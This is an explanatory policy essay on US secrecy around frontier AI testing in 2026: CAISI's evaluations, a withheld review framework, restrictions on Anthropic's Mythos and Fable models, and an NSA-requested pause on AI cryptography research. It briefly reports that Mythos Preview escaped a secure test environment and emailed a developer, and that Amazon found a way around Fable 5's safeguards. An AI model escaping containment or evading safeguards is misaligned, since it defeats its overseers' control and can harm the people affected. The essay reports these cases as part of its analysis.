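The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with companies and had been publishing some of the government's evaluations. On 9 June, a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI and that officials had told it to stop publishing its evaluations.

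Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and worried about foreign theft of American technology. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

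CAISI resumed publishing, at least for a while. On 17 July CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later CAISI (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which they updated in August. Officials may have been more willing to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones, though two reports are weak evidence for this.

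*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. By then CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The July reports therefore look like an exception.

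They also give some idea of how much risk publication carries. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser, the best American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 on average, and Kimi K3 in none. These results do not include instructions for carrying out an attack.

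However, CAISI also reported that the safeguards on both Chinese models do not stop them from helping to develop cyberattacks. That creates an attention hazard, because criminals can learn from the report which free models are worth trying. The harm is probably small, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and find this out by asking it for such help. A company considering installing the model may not run that test, so the warning probably helps defenders more than attackers.

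### The framework that companies could see

The order classified the tests but not the voluntary framework, which was meant to set out for companies how the review would work. Officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. One official told Axios that they would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

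People briefed on the framework described it to reporters anyway. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the government's 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in September that officials were in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a frontier model.

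Open models are exempt, including those from Chinese companies. An executive who had been briefed on the policy told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. The government has no practical way to make a Chinese company submit a model for review, but that doesn't explain why it also exempts open models made in the United States.

Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. A smaller company might not know whether its next model would qualify, while its largest competitors had commented on a draft. More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*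 (2026) included the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on 1 September. The group wanted the text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the review (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two weeks later the government produced 132 pages with almost everything blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

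On 30 October the government refused to release any of a further 30 records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy only the month before. The table summarises the government's index of those records, as described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

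| Withheld records | Pages | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

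Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Spies could learn from a list of trusted partners which organisations have a powerful model before anyone else, and the government took the names from companies' confidential customer lists. Withholding the entire framework is harder to justify. An official discussed it in August as though it were unclassified, but by October the government was citing national security to withhold all seven pages. It may contain a few sensitive details, but officials could black those out and release the rest.

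The government identified only the draft order as a record covering its legal authority for the review, so the public can't read its account of why the review is lawful, as happened with Section 215. Explaining the legal basis would not reveal which attacks the NSA can detect. Withholding that explanation is overclassification in the broader sense, because it denies the public a say in a major policy.

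### Mythos and GPT-5.6

Anthropic had started restricting its own models before the government did. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to *When Models are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), Anthropic reported that the model had found vulnerabilities in all operating systems and browsers. In one test, the model had also escaped from a secure environment and emailed a developer about it.

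Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly. It gave access to selected banks, software companies, communications firms and others through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic, rather than a government, chose this form of managed access. The programme began with about 20 organisations and grew to roughly 150 in more than 15 countries.

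An Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign, so it suspended access for nearly everyone.

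Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5 too. Defense One reported that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing. Other staff may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements. In an unusually quick case of scope creep, an export rule meant to keep the model from foreigners had cut off part of the American government.

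Mythos was available again on a limited basis by 29 June, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had made significant progress. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) also quoted David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as warning that such limits undercut the president's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

The government next asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that officials had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI released the model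 to the public on 9 July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Whether defenders gained time

The Glasswing partners probably gained something from having Mythos Preview for up to 63 days before Anthropic released Fable 5, and any flaws they fixed in that time made people outside the programme safer too. Open-weight models were still well behind at the end of that period. GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought was probably the best of them when it came out in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Kimi K3 was stronger, but in July it was still significantly below the best American models.

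With the illustrative rates from Commey's model of managed access (about five months for defenders and a year for attackers), a 63-day head start is long enough about a third of the time (2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45 × 63/365)) ≈ 0.33). This estimate is pessimistic because Fable 5 had safeguards that Mythos did not, so the partners kept some of their advantage after 9 June.

The restriction of 12 June probably hurt defenders more than it helped them. It interrupted work by Glasswing partners and the NSA's red teams for up to 17 days. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the letter, said other companies' models seemed to have the same problem. If so, attackers could have switched to one of those models.

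The government reportedly acted because it feared that China would get access to Mythos and because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. People familiar with Amazon's findings said the method got Fable to write proofs of concept, short programs that show that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on these, but security teams use them to understand and repair flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, saw a copy of the findings and said the prompts were meant for defensive work. She thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

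These critics use such tools in their work, and they may not have seen everything the government had. If officials had secret evidence that a foreign state was about to steal or misuse the model, a short suspension might have been sensible. An unclassified summary of the reasons would have helped outsiders judge this and let other companies know which abilities might get a model suspended. The critics feared that without one, companies might remove features that defenders rely on.

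GPT-5.6 is a milder case, since the limited release delayed public access by a few weeks at most and Altman had discussed the plan with officials beforehand. The delay gave the government time to test the model, but it was probably too short for most hospitals or small businesses to repair much, and they were not among the first to get access. The executive order does tell agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If agencies do this quickly, future delays could help more of the people who need the time.

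### Models held back in private

In December VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

He didn't name the models, say how many there were, or explain what the NSA had found, so his account is too vague for anyone to judge whether officials were right about a particular model. He probably wasn't trying to embarrass them, since he called what they were doing "smart, proactive thinking".

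It is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement in June that it was not overseeing all new models. Both could be true, since the government might examine only the most capable models. But "rejected" suggests that a company needed approval, and section 3 does not authorise officials to require approval. Perhaps the companies agreed to wait. A company that depends on government contracts, or has watched the Commerce Department suspend a rival's product, may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request.

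Privacy may suit both officials and the company. Officials don't have to defend a decision in public, and the company doesn't have to tell customers and investors that its model failed a security test. But other developers can't learn from the failure, and a court is unlikely to examine the officials' reasons if companies comply without a formal order. The export directive on Fable 5, by contrast, was public, so security experts could dispute it within days.

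### What state laws make public

California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from January 2027.

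California lets companies redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full version for five years.

Outsiders therefore know that something is missing and have some idea why. They know less about the models that the federal government has held back. The rule resembles Navaie's proposed log of restrictions but is better in one respect, because the company has to give its reason, which should distinguish commercial secrets from dangerous ones.

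The California system is weaker in other ways. Companies write their own frameworks and do most of their own tests, so even a candid published report may be useless for learning about risks the company missed. No company has the classified knowledge of real attacks that the NSA can use. California also keeps incident reports confidential, and the federal framework reportedly has no public standard for reporting incidents.

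The two systems may also conflict. If the NSA gives a model a high score on a classified test, the developer would have to leave that score out of its California report, even if it is the most important fact about the model's risk. Readers might then see a note that the company had removed something for national security reasons, but they could not tell whether it was a minor detail or the reason the government had wanted to delay the release.

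## The 2026 pause on AI research into code-breaking

Besides holding back finished models, the US government asked AI companies in late 2026 to stop research into code-breaking. The companies' warnings had prompted the request. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI privately since the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

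### How the pause became public

The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces how the pause became public. The Information reported on OpenAI's pause on 30 November, and three days later the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to stop. According to the *Times* account, as summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that worked closely with the agency.

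The fullest account is a Reuters story of 6 December, which appears in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said Google had also paused. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) and *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research* (Oreskovic, 2026) both retold the Reuters story but gave different dates for OpenAI.

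| Account | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, in Geo News | October | November | Paused "recently" |
| Wheatley | October | November | November |
| Oreskovic | Paused, no date | November | October |
| Faisal, from the *Times* | Request "in recent weeks" | Not mentioned | Request "in recent weeks" |

Oreskovic probably confused OpenAI with Anthropic. Only one of Reuters' sources gave the October date for Anthropic, and VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters' questions.

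### The warnings of early December

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Those computers could one day solve some of the mathematical problems that now protect data. The NSA's new reason for urgency was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but it did not name the affected systems.

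On the same day, the NSA and two other federal offices said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the three AI developers, backed the faster move.

People found it hard to reconcile an urgent warning with a reassurance. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes even cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how bad the threat was. Rumours had already spread that AI was about to solve P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. If computers can, much of modern encryption might be breakable. Wheatley reported that Bitcoin lost more than 20 percent of its value. Experts interviewed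 for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change their algorithms quickly.

Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm the situation on 5 December. They confirmed that they had found the weaknesses and reported them to the government, and said they had consulted it about what to disclose and when. They were withholding their methods and even the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they did not mention a pause.

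### What the models found

Most software flaws are mistakes in a particular program, which the company that made it can fix. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptographic methods, so every program that uses an affected method has the same weakness, and its owner has to replace the method.

A cipher can have a weakness and still be impractical to break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best known attack on a cipher takes 2¹²⁸ steps and someone finds one that takes 2¹⁰⁰. The new attack is about 270 million times faster, but a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years, so nobody's messages are in danger yet. If someone then cuts the attack to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine needs two weeks. Officials could therefore truthfully say that there was no immediate threat and still want everyone to hurry.

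Nobody outside a small group knows how large the real improvement was. The best outside confirmation came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The centre said the discovery concerned algorithms now in use, not post-quantum ones.

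The NSA's technical guidance contains a few hints. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies. That does not show those methods are the weak ones, because the government had never approved them for its sensitive networks. The guidance also allowed RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. The NSA would hardly allow this on military networks if it thought RSA had been broken.

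### The lattice papers

On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published in full other encryption results, which concerned lattices, or regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given point is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds, and the main American post-quantum standards rely on problems of this kind. To keep keys short, the standards use "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns might also help an attacker.

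One of the four papers describes a new attack on certain structured-lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack needs a quantum computer far more capable than any that exists. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly than usual as the problem gets bigger.

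This worries cryptographers because longer keys, the usual remedy for a weakened system, would help much less against a quasi-polynomial attack than against an exponential one. In a simplified example, if an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling the problem's size n from 512 to 1,024 multiplies the attacker's work by 2⁵¹². If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, a typical quasi-polynomial formula, the same change raises the work only from 2⁸¹ to 2¹⁰⁰, a factor of about 500,000.

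Before publishing, Anthropic gave the results to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel found that the attack does not break the current standards. It expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and said it remained confident in the standards, which it sets. Anthropic thought the work had no practical consequences for today's systems, but it became less confident in structured lattices over the long term.

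Anthropic published an attack during a reported pause on such research, perhaps because it had finished the work before October or because the NSA had asked it to stop only some kinds of cryptography research.

### Why one result was published and the other withheld

Publishing the lattice papers helped defenders most. Nobody can carry out the attack yet, but engineers are already choosing algorithms for equipment that may last for decades. Cryptographers can check the proofs, try to strengthen the attack and look for alternatives before the world finishes installing the new standards. A rival state gets the same head start on improving the attack, but would still need a quantum computer capable of running it.

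The publication also had drawbacks. Security experts complained that Anthropic had caused alarm over a machine that may be years away. Some organisations may also hesitate to replace their old encryption after reading about an attack on its successor, and delay would be dangerous if the old encryption is weaker. The panel's assessment and NIST's statement gave them good reasons not to wait.

The withheld findings concern systems that people already depend on, and an attacker may need only enough ordinary computers to use them. If the method were published, attackers could exploit it before most defenders had time to protect themselves. Secrecy also protects messages that spies have already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A diplomatic cable that somebody copied last year stays secret only while attackers don't know a better method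 of decrypting it, because a new encryption algorithm can't protect the existing copy.

But secrecy makes it harder for everyone else to defend themselves. A hospital cannot tell which of its systems to fix first. Independent cryptographers, who could assess the advance in the lattice papers, cannot judge whether this improvement was small or alarming. The missing details also made the public warnings harder to understand. When the NSA issued its warning, Matishak and Martin could not tell whether it referred to the lattice papers, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not say publicly that the two were unrelated until three days later.

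Officials could have reduced these harms without publishing the attack. They could have asked the review panel to examine the withheld findings in confidence and publish a short opinion on how urgent the findings were. They could also have told the public on 2 December that the weaknesses were separate from the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards, since the companies published both facts by the end of the week.

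### The controls under consideration

The NSA may want to make some of these restrictions last. Reuters' sources said it had sent AI companies proposals with three main parts:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking findings.
- Companies would limit how far their commercial customers could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

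Reuters could not determine whether the government meant these as formal rules, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary tests of AI models, does not authorise a mandatory licence. Reuters said that requiring clearances would be the strictest US limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s. By contrast, authors could ignore the NSA's objections in the voluntary review it ran in the 1980s.

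OpenAI's Sam Altman defended the government's role on a podcast, calling encryption "a little bit of special case" and saying that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". His support suggests that at least one company was partly willing to pause, although he also had reason to agree with the government because OpenAI needs its goodwill.

### Can secrecy last long enough?

The best argument for secrecy is that replacing encryption takes years. An executive order from June gives organisations until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys and until 2031 to change their digital signatures (Matishak and Martin). Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish everything. National security systems face an earlier deadline of 1 January under the NSA's own list of approved algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Some devices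 have the old method built into the hardware that checks whether their software is genuine, so their owners may have to replace them.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, about seven months after their statement. They had previously expected the move to take several years. They have far more money and engineers than a town water company, so their schedule is close to the best anyone can hope for.

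The time that rivals would need to find the same weaknesses is much less certain. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates are for models in general, and a Chinese laboratory might still need a lot of computing power and some luck to find a particular weakness. But Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that laboratories with similar models can make similar discoveries. The evidence would be stronger if they had said they found the same weaknesses.

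Commey's model of managed access, which treats both sides' finishing times as random, gives a rough estimate of the chance that defenders finish first. This chance is the attackers' average time divided by the sum of both averages. If attackers take 90 days on average and defenders take 207, it is 90/(90 + 207), or about 30 percent.

| Average time to migrate | Rediscovery in 90 days | Rediscovery in 1 year | Rediscovery in 5 years |
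|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 30% | 64% | 90% |
| 3 years | 8% | 25% | 63% |

The five-year column uses the Defense Science Board's 1970 guess at how long secrets last, and the one-year column uses the limit it advised for anything vital. The percentages are only illustrative, because real migrations don't finish at random. But secrecy is more likely than not to last long enough only if rivals take longer to find the weakness than defenders take to replace the method. If the 90-day estimate is even roughly right, most organisations will still be using the old encryption when somebody else works out how to attack it.

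The harm from theft also depends on how long China would need to find the weaknesses on its own. If it would need five years, a spy who copied the files could save it most of that time, and tight security at the companies would be very valuable. If it would need three months, the spy would save it three months at most. Even that could matter to a bank in the middle of changing its systems, so the companies had good reason to restrict access to the findings, but the risk of theft is a weaker reason to stop the research.

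### The case against slowing research

A company can keep a discovery secret and still look for more. A pause leaves less for spies to steal, and it prevents an American model from finding the complete break that people fear. But it stops the companies from learning which other methods are weak and how quickly the known attacks might improve. NIST said on 3 December that it and other cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections because of what AI can do. They would do this better with the research that the NSA had asked the companies to pause.

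Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, made a similar case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement and added that systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them. This argument is odd coming from two companies that had reportedly stopped making such attempts, and they may have meant it partly as a message to the government.

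The long migration times support Goldwasser's position. If a bank needs three years to replace its encryption, it should hear about a weakness as early as possible, which requires someone to find it. Her argument would be less persuasive if American laboratories were so far ahead that nobody else would make these discoveries for a decade. In that case a pause might postpone the danger until most people had moved to the new standards.

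Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the controls would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. He is right in the long run, but governments have kept mathematical secrets for useful periods. GCHQ was about four years ahead of the public on public-key methods, and outsiders took at least 16 years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis. A few years would be enough for many organisations to migrate. Soghoian's objection depends on AI having made rediscovery much faster. That is likely, but nobody has measured it for this kind of problem.

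The pause also reduces whatever lead the Americans have. One of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months. If Chinese laboratories really were 90 days behind in code-breaking and kept working, they could have closed about two-thirds of the gap in that time.

Castro argues that restricting the people who look for weaknesses could leave American consumers and businesses more exposed. The argument applies especially to the proposed limits on customers. A programmer who asks a model to check her company's encryption may use the same words as someone who wants to attack it, and a cautious filter would refuse both. The attacker could switch to a foreign open-weight model, but the programmer's employer might forbid her to use one.

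### Foreign staff and the NSA's two jobs

American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and many of them could not easily get a US clearance. The companies would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research if the government classified it. They would still remember the research, and if they left for laboratories abroad, the rule could shorten the rediscovery time it was meant to protect.

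A clearance rule could be reasonable for a few people who handle a finished attack on a system in use, and it would also limit how many people could leak the attack. Applying the rule to cryptography research in general would exclude many people who find and repair weaknesses. Its scope would also be hard to define, because much of the relevant mathematics has other uses and a researcher may not know that a result threatens a cipher until she has proved it.

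Another worry about the proposed first look is that the NSA's two jobs conflict. The agency protects American codes, but its code-breakers benefit from a weakness in widely used encryption for as long as nobody repairs it. Soghoian complained to Reuters, in a remark quoted by Wheatley, that outsiders can never tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge there. EternalBlue and Dual_EC both give reason to share his distrust.

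The NSA's conduct in this case is mostly reassuring. It told the public to abandon vulnerable encryption, and sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. Foreign governments can follow the same advice, which will make some of them harder to spy on. The NSA had known about the companies' progress for months by then, but some of that time may have gone into checking the findings and writing the guidance.

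The NSA's good conduct in one case does not make it safe to always let the agency see findings first, especially if it could then delay warnings indefinitely. A deadline would help. The government could let the NSA examine a finding for a fixed period, after which the company could tell NIST and the makers of affected products in confidence. Google's Project Zero gives software companies 90 days to fix a flaw. That would be far too short to replace an algorithm everywhere, but it should be long enough for the NSA to decide whom to warn.
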